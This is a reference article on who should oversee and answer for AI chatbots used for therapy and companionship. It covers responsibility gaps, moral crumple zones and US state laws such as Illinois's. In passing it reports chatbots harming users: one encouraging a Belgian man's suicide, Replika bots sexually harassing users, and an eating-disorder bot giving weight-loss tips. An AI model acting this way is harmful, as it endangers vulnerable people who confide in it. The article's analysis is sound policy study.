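# Human responsibility for AI systems in therapy, companionship and other intimate settings

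## What being responsible for an AI's intimate conversations requires

Human responsibility for AI in intimate settings covers which people should oversee users' conversations with chatbots about their private lives, and which people should answer for the harm when a conversation goes wrong. People confide in general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, in apps sold for therapy or coaching, and in companion chatbots, which are designed or used for a continuing emotional or romantic relationship. They write about suicidal thoughts, sex, bereavement and being alone. Lawmakers, professional bodies and chatbot companies have proposed various people to oversee these conversations, including licensed clinicians, company reviewers, parents, welfare workers and friends chosen by the user. The proposals differ a good deal in what these people could see and do.

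An invented but ordinary case illustrates the difficulty. At half past one on a weeknight, a woman who divorced last year is using a chatbot to write a job application. Halfway through, she adds that she has been thinking her children would manage better without her. A few seconds later the chatbot replies in a warm tone, gives her the number of a crisis line and asks how long she has felt this way. She types that it was only a bad day and goes back to the application, and nobody else has read any of the conversation.

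Several people might be responsible for that reply. Engineers trained the model, and managers at the same company decided when to release it and which messages should reach a human reviewer. Another firm may have built the app on top of the model. The reviewer, if there is one, might open the conversation the next morning or never. The woman's therapist may have recommended the app, or she may have named her sister as an emergency contact. If she were fifteen, her parents might also be responsible, and in some countries so might a welfare worker or a police officer. Some would include the woman herself because she chose to use the app, though it is odd to make the person at risk responsible for her own rescue.

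Her message belongs to the *intimate domain*, which covers settings where people disclose sensitive personal matters, such as mental health, sexuality, relationships, grief or loneliness. A *guardian role* is the standing duty of an identified person or group to protect a user of an AI system from harm. It is wider than legal guardianship, in which the law empowers a parent or other person to decide for a minor or for an adult who lacks capacity. The sister or the reviewer can have a guardian role without any power to decide for the woman. *Accountability* means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. A guardian role can exist without accountability. For example, the sister will feel guilty if she sleeps through the call, but no tribunal will hold her to account.

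### Kinds of responsibility

The word "responsible" has several senses, and in the woman's case they apply to different people. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (Lauwaert and Oimann, 2025) distinguishes them with the example of a scientist who drops a tube of poison and kills her colleagues. If she stumbled because a fly got in her eye, she is only causally responsible, meaning that she played a part in the events. If she dropped the tube on purpose, she is also morally responsible, and others may rightly blame or punish her. Her job also gave her duties, such as checking the tubes for cracks, which the paper calls her role responsibility. Professional responsibility is a kind of role responsibility. A clinician owes certain things to a patient as a member of a profession, and the profession can usually discipline members who fall short.

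Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, note that some kinds of civil liability require only fairly simple causal control over an event, while criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A company can therefore owe damages for an AI's reply even when no employee deserves punishment for it.

The chatbot itself can be ruled out as the responsible party. Lauwaert and Oimann argue that blame makes sense only for someone whom it can affect, and they find it absurd to blame present-day software. Legal reasoning leads to much the same conclusion. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), existing law treats a chatbot as an object that cannot speak in the legal sense, so responsibility for harm from its "speech" must lie elsewhere.

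### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

It may also be that no one is responsible. A *responsibility gap* is a harm for which no person had enough knowledge or control to deserve the blame. Andreas Matthias introduced the term for machines that learn in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argues that it is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose among alternatives. With ordinary products, the operating manual determines who had that control. Someone who burns down the house with a normally functioning candle is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. This division is disrupted when a machine learns, because it changes its own rules while it runs.

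Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, learns which kinds are easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not command it to do so. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and that the vehicle based its decision on experience it gathered after landing. Supervision would not always help, because some machines have more information than the operator or run too fast for a person to follow. Matthias concludes that the responsibility gap will widen, because societies will not give up such machines.

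Chatbots partly fit this description. Matthias wrote that the programmer of a learning machine gives some control to its environment, and in a chat the environment is mostly the user, whose messages shape every reply. No engineer wrote or could have predicted the sentence the woman read at half past one.

Lauwaert and Oimann object that control at the moment of harm is the wrong test of responsibility. Suppose a driver who knows he has epilepsy sets off anyway, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. He could not steer during the seizure, but he is still responsible because he took a known risk. By the same reasoning, people who deploy an AI system are responsible for the kinds of accident they could foresee, even if they could not foresee the particular one. Lauwaert and Oimann allow that there may be a responsibility gap when the harm was unforeseeable. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*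 (2025) concedes less. It argues that the designer, the hospital and the physician each carry a share of responsibility, and that an AI error nobody could have expected creates no more of a gap than an unforeseeable allergic reaction to a drug. This last point is closer to Matthias's view than it seems, because he also accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault and that society then bears the loss. However, he doubts that people will tolerate this as such accidents multiply.

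The dispute is unresolved. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes fatalists, who think nothing can close the gap; deflationists, who think existing institutions can handle it; and a range of proposals in between.

The objection seems strong for intimate conversations, at least against companies. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) starts from a moral version of the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm to others. It compares chatbots with novels and video games. Goethe could not alter *The Sorrows of Young Werther* once readers had it, whatever they then did, but a chatbot company can monitor use, notice a pattern and change the product. For example, the company behind the companion app Replika cut back erotic role-play after noticing that its chatbots were sexually harassing users. Voinea and colleagues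 concede that monitoring tools handle sarcasm and idiom badly, and that some harms will surprise everyone. But a suicidal message from a user is hardly a surprise, since by 2023 journalists had reported the suicide of a Belgian man whom a chatbot called Eliza had encouraged.

This is less conclusive about the other people on the list. A reviewer who never received the woman's message had neither knowledge nor control, so under Matthias's reasoning the reviewer has an excuse even if the managers do not. Lawsuits against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, have begun to test the separate question of whether courts will blame a company in such a case.

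In practice, people look for someone to blame even when no one may be responsible by a philosopher's standards, and they often blame whoever was most directly involved. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that collapses to absorb a crash. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. Elish argues that, while a car's crumple zone protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology and leaves its operator with the blame.

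One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident primarily to human error in a front-page headline.

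Timing mattered more in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The crew had to fly the plane themselves, though two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours watching automated systems. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. Under the certification standards that Elish describes, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so by those standards only the pilots could have failed.

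A chat service could easily end up with the same arrangement. If its written procedure has a reviewer look at every flagged conversation, the company can respond to a death by saying the procedure was sound and blaming the reviewer for being slow.

Elish herself describes a case that the crumple zone idea doesn't fit. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and blame went to the manufacturer's software rather than the technicians. The harm emerged after months of inquiry, and the technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain. Chatbot cases may resemble this one more than Three Mile Island, since the damaging transcript often surfaces long afterwards. Elish also studied press coverage and American attitudes, not court judgments. And operators are sometimes at fault. Uber had disabled automatic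 braking in the test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, but the safety driver may have been streaming television, so calling her a crumple zone does not settle how much of the blame she deserved.

### Control, and laws that require oversight

If people with too little control end up with the blame, one remedy is to give them enough control. The phrase *meaningful human control* comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments used it for the principle that humans must stay in control of lethal force and morally responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven complained that nobody had worked out what the phrase meant. They argue that a person can be present and still control very little, either because their whole task is to push a button when a light comes on or because they lack the information or composure to do anything better. They propose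 two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons, in circumstances that have not yet arisen as well as those that have. An image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies illustrates the failure. It had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A risk detector that reacted only to the word "suicide" would have the same defect. It would flag a student's essay on *Hamlet* and miss a mother who thinks her children would manage better without her. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say the standard varies with the setting, so a robot in healthcare should be more responsive to signs of distress than one in a shop.

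Tracing requires at least one person, somewhere in the design or use of the system, who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. In one military example, the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept the responsibility but overrate the weapon. Nobody in the example has both kinds of understanding, and the same could happen with engineers and clinicians.

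The responsible person need not be present when the harm occurs. On this view, a pilot should check before take-off whether the cockpit will let him do his duty in an emergency, and designers should make that check feasible. The woman's therapist would then owe it to her to look into the app before recommending it, but not to monitor her conversations at half past one.

The weak point is that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons the system has to track. They also accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad ends, which is a large concession for companion chatbots. If managers want users to stay online as long as possible, fully understand what that does to users, and build a chatbot that reliably keeps them there, the product could pass both tests. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, also found an ambiguity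 in the idea and tried to resolve it so that designers could use it.

*The Start Button Problem* (2025) raises a separate worry, that keeping people in control may forfeit the benefits of automation, and adds that this approach has not won much consensus. Matthias had made the point more bluntly in a footnote, writing that with a human expert for every machine, "nobody would need the machine in the first place". The worry applies to the woman's case, since she was writing to a chatbot partly because no therapist sees patients at that hour.

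Legislators have mostly required a human somewhere in the process without addressing these difficulties. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) collected 41 policy documents from around the world that do this, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. The European Union's data protection regulation restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Canada requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI. Washington State lets its agencies use facial recognition in some cases if high-impact decisions receive "meaningful human review".

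Green argues that most research on how people work with algorithms suggests people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. (Related research on vigilance, or how well people stay alert while monitoring, applies most directly to services such as Grow Therapy's AI coach, where clinicians review a selection of conversations.) Green also argues that the policies cause harm, because they let an agency use an algorithm that may be inaccurate or biased, without fixing it, once a human overseer is added. When the algorithm hurts someone, the agency and the vendor can blame a front-line employee. On this account, an oversight law can itself create moral crumple zones.

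Green proposes *institutional oversight* of algorithms, in two stages. First, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision and give evidence that the planned human oversight works. It could not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, even with a human overseer. Second, the agency would have to publish the justification, and could start using the algorithm only after public review and approval.

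It is uncertain how far Green's analysis applies to chatbots. His examples are judges using risk scores and welfare offices using eligibility software, though a footnote extends much of the analysis beyond government. Reading a distressed person's messages is a different task from second-guessing a score, and some clinicians are trained to do it. His practical complaint applies more directly. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes his remark to the *Financial Times* that overseers are "on a tight schedule", with many cases to review. His remedy is harder to transfer because the maker of a companion chatbot has no electorate to submit its plans to, so a regulator would have to stand in for one. His demand for evidence applies almost unchanged, and a company that offers human review as a safeguard should be able to show that its reviewers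 catch the problems they are meant to catch.

### Five questions

These works suggest five questions to ask about anyone who is supposed to watch over an AI's intimate conversations:

1. Can the person see the conversation?
2. Can they judge it?
3. Can they act on it?
4. Can they do so in time?
5. Can anyone hold them to account?

The list is this reference's own summary, and none of the authors gives it in this form.

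An overseer can fail to see what is happening or fail to judge it correctly. The operators at Three Mile Island might have judged well with a proper gauge, and a reviewer who receives one flagged sentence without the hour of conversation before it is in a similar position. A reviewer who sees the whole conversation can still miss what matters in it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer searches for cues that indicate a risk, and lapses of attention, motivation or training make those cues harder to find. A psychologist and a tired contractor could rate the woman's message quite differently.

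The power to act affects how overseers see their own role, as well as the outcome. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. If that holds elsewhere, a reviewer who can only tick a box may also come to feel that the conversation is not really their concern. The question about time comes from Flight 447 and from Matthias's observation that some machines act faster than their supervisors can follow.

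Elish draws on an older analysis by Helen Nissenbaum, who called accountability answerability and named four obstacles to it in computing: many people are involved, people accept bugs as normal, they habitually blame the computer, and companies own software without being liable for it. All four could apply to the woman's chatbot.

These five questions closely resemble a definition by Sterz and colleagues, quoted in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which says an overseer is effective only with "causal power, epistemic access, self-control, and fitting intentions". Epistemic access covers seeing and judging, and causal power covers acting, presumably in time. Self-control and fitting intentions, roughly staying attentive and wanting to do the job well, have no counterpart among the questions because outsiders can rarely check them. Accountability is a rough substitute,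 because people who expect to explain themselves have a reason to pay attention.

### In the loop, on the loop, and takeover

What responsibility requires depends heavily on where in the process the person is involved. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) lists the usual terms, including "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", as points at which people enter a technical process.

With a *human in the loop*, a person reviews each AI output before or soon after it reaches the user. For example, a clinic might have a nurse read and approve every reply its chatbot drafts. The nurse can stop a bad reply before it does damage, but the patient has to wait for the nurse, who may start approving replies without reading them carefully late in a long shift.

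With a *human on the loop*, a person supervises the system as a whole and reads only selected or flagged conversations. For example, a company reviewer might read the conversations that software flagged overnight. One reviewer can cover far more users this way, but the oversight then depends heavily on what the software flags. The woman's remark about a bad day could be enough to drop her from the queue.

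*Human takeover* means that a person replaces the AI during a conversation. For example, a counsellor on night duty receives an alert, reads the exchange and starts typing to the user under her own name, while the chatbot stops. This is one form of *escalation*, the passing of a conversation from the AI to a human reviewer, clinician, relative, crisis service or the police. It also raises what engineers call the handoff problem, which is that people do badly when they have to step into an emergency at the last minute. Elish notes that Google's self-driving car programme changed direction after deciding that it could not reasonably solve this problem. A counsellor has some advantages over a pilot who takes over from an autopilot, because she has a transcript to read and a pause of a minute or two is usually survivable. But she arrives as a stranger, and a user who picked a chatbot to avoid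 talking to a person may just close the app.

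## Laws and professional codes that make a licensed clinician answerable

When a licensed counsellor takes over a conversation, the user may not know her, but the state has her identity on record, has checked her training and can revoke her licence. That makes licensed clinicians obvious candidates to answer for AI systems that talk about mental health. Since 2025, several American states have passed laws based on this idea. Some reserve therapy for clinicians and restrict AI to a supporting role, while others mainly stop companies from presenting a chatbot as a clinician.

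Counts of the states with laws aimed at AI therapy differ. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) listed Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont in November 2026. A table that an app company published two weeks earlier, *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), has only six states because it includes Utah but omits Colorado and Maine. Together the two lists name eight states. Some of these laws are not outright bans. Tennessee only forbids advertising or presenting an AI as a qualified mental health professional, and Utah allows mental health chatbots under certain conditions.

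### How a licence creates accountability

American states generally forbid people to practise as psychologists or counsellors without a licence. Getting one usually takes a graduate degree, a long period of supervised practice and an exam. The clinician must then follow a code of conduct on matters such as confidentiality and competence. A client, relative or colleague who thinks the clinician has broken the code can complain to the state licensing board, which can investigate, reprimand the clinician, restrict her practice or take away her licence. A client who suffers harm can also sue for malpractice, but generally has to prove that the clinician fell below the standard of a reasonably careful member of the profession and that this caused the harm.

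A licence therefore helps with two of the five questions about an overseer, whether she can judge a conversation and whether anyone can hold her to account. It doesn't ensure that she sees the conversation or that she is awake to respond at half past one in the morning.

Boards also depend heavily on complaints. When California considered its own AI therapy bill, the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026) gave no firm estimate of the cost to licensing boards, because the cost would vary with the number of complaints and resulting investigations. A client who doesn't know that software wrote her therapist's notes is unlikely to complain about them. The complaints system therefore needs rules that make therapists disclose their use of AI, although these rules are usually defended on grounds of privacy and consent.

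Sanctions are also harsher for a therapist than for a software company, because a therapist who loses her licence loses her livelihood. The company has no licence, so the state has to rely on fines and court orders, and a fine that would ruin a small practice may be trivial to a large company.

### The Illinois Act

The strictest model is Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which began as House Bill 1806 and became Public Act 104-0054 on 1 August 2025 (Illinois General Assembly, official bill history, *HB1806*, 2025). Rhode Island copied its structure almost word for word in June 2026, as Moen notes.

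The Illinois Act has a general rule and a separate rule for clinicians. Under the general rule, no person or company may provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public in the state, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. "Therapy" covers services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health.

The rule for clinicians limits what they can delegate. A licensed professional may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. She may not let it "detect emotions or mental states" either. AI can generate treatment plans and recommendations, but only if she reviews and approves them. (A press release from supporters, the Illinois House Democrats' *Rep Barbara Hernandez backs AI healthcare reform bill* (2025), said therapists could not use AI to make treatment plans at all. The Act as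 passed is less strict.)

Therapeutic communication is a broad category that includes offering reassurance or empathy to a person in distress, provided this happens in a clinical or professional setting. If the divorced woman's therapist had supplied the chatbot that answered her, its warm reply would almost certainly have been illegal.

AI may do only support work. It can schedule appointments, process insurance claims and draft messages about logistics. It can also prepare therapy notes, look for trends in anonymised data and find outside services for a client. If the therapist records or transcribes a session and uses AI for any of these last three tasks, she must first tell the client in writing what the AI is for and get written consent. Agreeing to general terms of use does not count as consent.

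The Act permits little use of AI in the conversation itself, even when a therapist reviews the output. If software drafts every message to a client and the therapist reads each one before sending it, the AI is arguably not interacting with the client directly. But the Act permits AI to perform only support tasks that involve no therapeutic communication, and drafting a comforting message probably doesn't qualify.

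The ban on detecting emotions also causes problems for supervision on the loop. A therapist might reasonably want software to scan the messages her clients send overnight and put the most worrying ones at the top of her list. But software that flags a client as suicidal looks a lot like software that detects a mental state, so in Illinois she would risk a penalty for using it. It is odd for a law meant to keep clinicians in charge to take away one of the few tools that could help them notice an emergency.

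The Act does not define review. It sets no minimum time and does not require a record of what the therapist changed or evidence that reviews catch mistakes, which is the kind of evidence Green wanted from government agencies. A therapist who skims an AI-drafted plan between appointments and clicks "approve" may well have complied, though a court could still find her negligent if the plan harmed the client.

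The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation enforces the Act. It can investigate suspected violations and, after a hearing, impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each one, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The Act doesn't define what counts as one violation, so the maximum penalty for a large AI company could be negligible if each product counts as one, or enormous if each conversation does. Moen found nothing in the Act that gives an injured user the right to sue.

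The Act's list of licensed professionals runs from clinical psychologists to music therapists but excludes physicians, so its limits on delegation do not seem to bind psychiatrists, who are physicians. Read literally, the Act would also bar psychiatrists from conducting therapy, which legislators almost certainly did not intend.

### Full responsibility, and the comparison with a trainee

A therapist who uses AI for the permitted tasks must keep "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use associated with the system". This resembles supervising a trainee who sees clients before qualifying. The supervisor cannot sit in on every session, so she discusses cases, reads notes and perhaps listens to some recordings, and she is responsible for the quality of that supervision.

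If a trainee harms a client, a court can hold the supervisor liable for her own carelessness, such as assigning a suicidal client to a beginner. It can also make an employer pay for a trainee's negligence even when the employer did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability, and in some arrangements it applies to the supervisor too.

Only a supervisor's liability for their own carelessness carries over easily to AI. Vicarious liability requires somebody whose negligence can be attributed to an employer or supervisor, and existing law treats a chatbot as an object. Without a special rule, then, a therapist would usually be liable for choosing a bad tool or failing to check its work. The Illinois wording could go further. If an AI system left a client's mention of an overdose out of the session notes, and even a careful reader would have missed the omission, a court would have to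 decide whether "full responsibility" makes the therapist liable anyway or only restates her ordinary duty to take care.

If a statute holds a therapist responsible even for AI errors she could not have found, it makes her a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for failures she had little control over. Supporters might reply that she chose to use the tool and can stop using it, just as a driver with epilepsy could have chosen not to drive. That seems fair for session notes, which she can check against her memory, but less fair for an analysis of thousands of data points that she cannot redo.

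A trainee is also personally answerable. Nevada's law allows providers in training to be disciplined, and California includes trainees in its legal definition of a psychotherapist. So when a trainee makes a mistake, both the trainee and the supervising therapist may have to explain themselves to someone with power over their careers, whereas only the therapist would have to if software made the same mistake. A trainee can also tell her supervisor that a case is beyond her. Some AI systems do something similar, but the therapist needs evidence that they do it reliably.

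### Vermont, Colorado, Nevada and Utah

Other states have given the clinician noticeably different jobs.

| State | May AI hold a therapeutic conversation with a client? | What must the clinician review? | Who enforces the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | No | AI-generated treatment plans and recommendations, and data analysis | State regulator, up to $10,000 per violation |
| Nevada | No | Accuracy of AI-generated records and session notes | State health division, up to $15,000 per violation; licensing boards |
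| Colorado | Only while the clinician takes part in real time | AI outputs used in support tasks, and treatment plans | Licensing boards for clinicians; consumer protection law for companies |
| Vermont | Apparently, if a professional reviews and approves the service | Any mental health services | Attorney General and private lawsuits; professional discipline |
| Utah | Yes, with disclosure | Moen lists no such duty | Consumer protection division, up to $2,500 per violation |

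The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) lets professionals use AI tools that comply with federal health privacy law, provided they review and approve any mental health services. Two drafts of the bill, H.816, defined "clinical responsibility" as a professional's duty to "review, approve, and remain legally accountable for" any use of AI in mental health services, but lawmakers dropped the definition before passing the bill. The governor signed it on 17 June 2026.

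The law therefore kept the duty to review and approve but dropped the explicit mention of legal accountability. This may matter less than it appears to, because Vermont treats prohibited use of AI as unprofessional conduct, which a board can discipline, and the law leaves other legal remedies in place. A clearer definition might still have helped clinicians understand what responsibility they were accepting.

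Vermont's law is looser than the Illinois Act in other ways. It lets professionals prescribe or recommend digital treatments that the Food and Drug Administration has cleared. Lawmakers also removed the original bill's ban on detecting emotions. The answerable person doesn't need a licence, because the definition of a mental health professional includes psychotherapists who are only on a state roster. Vermont's AI advisory council must report by 15 January 2027 on whether the legislature should do more.

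Vermont does not specify when the review must happen, so a professional could plausibly satisfy the wording by approving a course of automated exercises in advance or by reading the transcripts the next day. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning restrictions on the use of artificial intelligence relating to psychotherapy services* (HB26-1195) allows AI to communicate therapeutically with a client only when the clinician, the client and the AI are interacting at the same time. Its definition of "synchronous" expressly excludes reviewing an interaction afterwards.

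Colorado's rule puts the clinician in the best position of any of these laws to prevent harm, because she sees the conversation as it happens and can interrupt. But it also removes most of the reason for using AI, since a therapist who attends the whole conversation saves no time and still cannot see anyone at night. Services that want one clinician to cover many AI conversations, such as Grow Therapy's, depend on reviewing conversations afterward, which Colorado does not accept for therapy.

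However, Colorado exempts many wellness tools. A therapist can recommend software for journaling, breathing exercises, therapeutic homework, coaching or safety planning if it doesn't diagnose or treat mental disorders and clearly states that it is no substitute for clinical care. The inclusion of safety planning is surprising, since clinicians use the term to mean working out with a suicidal person what to do in a crisis. The strict rule thus applies to anything labelled psychotherapy, while rather similar conversations under another label can go ahead unattended.

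Colorado also tries to divide the blame between clinician and company. Its consumer protection provisions hold the developer or deployer liable for defects attributable to them, and do not make the clinician liable for those defects. No other law compared here addresses the moral crumple zone so directly. The protection is modest, because the clause does not stop a client from suing the clinician for malpractice under other law.

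Nevada's AB 406, which took effect in July 2025, focuses more on what companies claim and build (its text is in an appendix to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis*, 2026). An AI provider may not represent its system as a therapist, counsellor or psychiatrist, or as able to provide professional mental health care. It also may not offer a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as such care if a person did it. Clinicians may not use AI to provide care directly to patients. They can use it for administration, but must independently check the accuracy of any records or session notes it produces. Public schools may not use AI to do the mental health work of a counsellor, psychologist or social worker.

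Utah's HB 452, by contrast, in effect makes the company, rather than a clinician, the main party answerable for a mental health chatbot. Moen reports that the chatbot must disclose that it is AI before the first use, after seven days without use, and whenever the user asks. The company may not sell users' health information or use what they type to target advertisements. Filing a safety policy with the state gives the company a possible defence against later state action.

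### California's veto

California nearly joined the stricter group. The state's associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists sponsored Senator Steve Padilla's SB 903. Ibarra (2026) reported in *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice* that Padilla wanted to let AI support clinicians and do administrative work, but not practise psychotherapy. As passed, the bill would have stopped people and companies from offering therapy provided by a companion chatbot, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor’s desk*. It would also have placed limits on clinicians much like those in Illinois.

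LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records that the bill passed the Assembly by 74 votes to 1 and the Senate by 40 to 0. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. Both votes were well above the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but as of LegiScan's last entry, the Senate had not yet considered an override.

Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), an essay by Azra Bihorac, explains that the bill would have let AI score a mental health questionnaire but required a professional to interpret the result. Newsom objected to the amount of review, including direct approval of routine screening decisions, and thought the restrictions were too broad. He invited legislators to keep working on ways to preserve professional judgment. The licensing board, the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, also had reservations about an earlier version. Its staff had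 recommended supporting the April text, but by July the board's position was "support if amended".

On the day of the veto, Newsom signed California's AB 1979, which bars AI from independently performing functions reserved for licensed clinicians. The law also requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to protect clinicians' independent judgement when software informs care, and it extends medical confidentiality to health care chatbots.

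Newsom also vetoed AB 2575, which matters more for who gets the blame. The bill would have protected clinicians from retaliation when they overrode decision software. It would also have limited a defendant's ability to argue, after a patient was harmed, that the clinician should have overridden the software. Newsom objected that the retaliation rules would have the state's Labor Commissioner ruling on clinical standards, but his veto message did not discuss the limit on that defence. Nonalgorithmic points out that giving clinicians the final judgement does not settle what happens when they resist a system their employer has bought and encouraged everyone to use.

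Bihorac's point applies well beyond California. A hospital therapist who rejects an AI-drafted plan may have to justify the delay to a manager, and if she accepts it, she may have to justify the plan to her board. If a law makes her responsible but doesn't protect her when she disagrees with the plan, she is accountable for a decision she only partly controls.

### What the professions ask of clinicians

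Licensing boards were already working on AI before these laws passed. A November 2024 guidance document for state counselling boards, *Supporting the Safe and Ethical Use of AI in Mental Health Counseling*, states that counsellors remain responsible for the care they deliver, whatever tools they use, and that boards should handle a complaint involving AI as they would any other.

The document, which the California Board of Behavioral Sciences attached to its analysis, gives counsellors fairly concrete guidance. Before using a tool, they should check whether its developer works to reduce bias and improve care, and whether its services fall within the counsellor's scope of practice. They should tell clients which third parties will receive their information, what the risks and benefits are, and whether outside services such as billing firms use AI. They should also tell the developer if a tool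 behaves unexpectedly, and switch off smart speakers during sessions.

The advice on crises is stricter. Counsellors should use "great caution" with AI in crisis work and, when in doubt, respond in person. The document warns that chatbots with no escalation procedure may be unsafe. This advice is sensible, but counsellors can follow it only if they know there is a crisis.

Under a model consent form for AI-written notes, the counsellor reviews and approves the notes before they enter the client's record, and the client signs to accept the use of AI. The form states that "human oversight is always involved". The counsellor, not the software vendor, makes that promise to the client. Anyone using the form should probably work out first what the oversight will consist of.

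The form is a poor fit for some of the new laws. It describes AI that tracks a client's mood and offers insights to the therapist, which might count as detecting emotions under Illinois law. It also warns that clients who refuse AI may have to seek care elsewhere, but in Colorado a therapist cannot deny services to a client for refusing to let AI record or transcribe sessions.

In 2025 the American Psychological Association, the main professional body for psychologists in the United States, issued ethical guidance on using AI for psychologists who work in health care. Under this guidance, psychologists should tell clients how they use AI and obtain informed consent. They should also examine a tool's accuracy, possible bias and handling of data, and should not let its output replace their own judgement.

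Guidance like this carries no penalties, but it can have indirect legal force. A board deciding a complaint, or an expert witness in a malpractice case, can use it as evidence of what a careful clinician would have done. Its main weakness is that an individual therapist cannot test most of what it asks her to check. She can read a vendor's privacy policy and try the product for an evening, but she has to rely on the vendor's word about how often the product misses a veiled mention of suicide, because she can't run the thousands of simulated conversations needed to measure it.

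### Whether the bans keep qualified people out

In *Mental Health Professionals Should Oversee AI, Not Face Sanctions for Doing So*, the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours limited government, argues that the Illinois and Nevada laws reduce safety. The essay accepts that chatbots give dangerous advice, and its examples include a chatbot for people with eating disorders that offered tips on losing weight. But it argues that people will keep using chatbots anyway, and that the bans remove the professionals who could make the chatbots safer.

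According to the R Street Institute, a psychologist in Illinois could not legally have a socially anxious client rehearse a difficult conversation with a chatbot, however closely she monitored it. Nor could she supervise a study meant to find and fix a chatbot's dangerous advice, but a life coach with no mental health licence could guide a client through a chatbot session. The institute adds that the ban was unnecessary, because licensing rules already allowed serious sanctions for letting AI work unsupervised or billing for output nobody had reviewed.

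The point about supervised exercises looks right, because the Act makes no exception for AI conversations that a therapist assigns and monitors. The effect on research is less certain. The Act does not mention research, but a psychologist could reasonably worry that a study with real patients would count as letting AI communicate with clients. Colorado and Vermont both exempt studies approved by an ethics board, so a ban does not have to deter research. Colorado's list of permitted wellness tools also covers the journaling in the R Street Institute's examples and probably some of the structured exercises.

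The claim about life coaches is weaker. The R Street Institute says they have an explicit safe harbour, but the Act's exceptions cover only religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy. A coach who used a chatbot to improve a client's mental health might well be offering therapy without a licence, since the definition of therapy includes the word "improve". A coach who stuck to careers or confidence would probably be safe. The comparison still has some force in practice, because a coach can describe her services vaguely, while a psychologist has to worry about a licensing board.

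Supporters of the laws argue that impersonating a clinician should be no more acceptable in mental health than in the rest of medicine. In the Illinois House Democrats' press release, Representative Barbara Hernandez compared AI therapy to a patient with severe stomach pain being diagnosed by someone pretending to have medical training. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026), raised a related worry about people relying too heavily on "AI therapists" with no clinical oversight.

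This is a good argument against unsupervised chatbots that claim to be therapists, but it doesn't answer the R Street Institute's objection, which is about supervised ones. A better reply would be that a clinician's involvement makes a weak product look trustworthy. If a psychologist recommends a chatbot, her client will reasonably assume that she has checked it and is monitoring it, when she may have done neither. Research on human oversight makes this a serious concern, though it seems a stronger reason to demand evidence that supervision works than to forbid supervised use.

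The laws also have mixed aims. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois enacts act prohibiting AI therapy* (2025) quotes a description of the Illinois law that lists protecting the jobs of the state's behavioural health providers among its aims. Professional associations sponsored the California bill. This is a reason to ask whether a particular restriction protects clients or providers' incomes, though the safety case may still be right, since the people who treat patients are well placed to notice harm.

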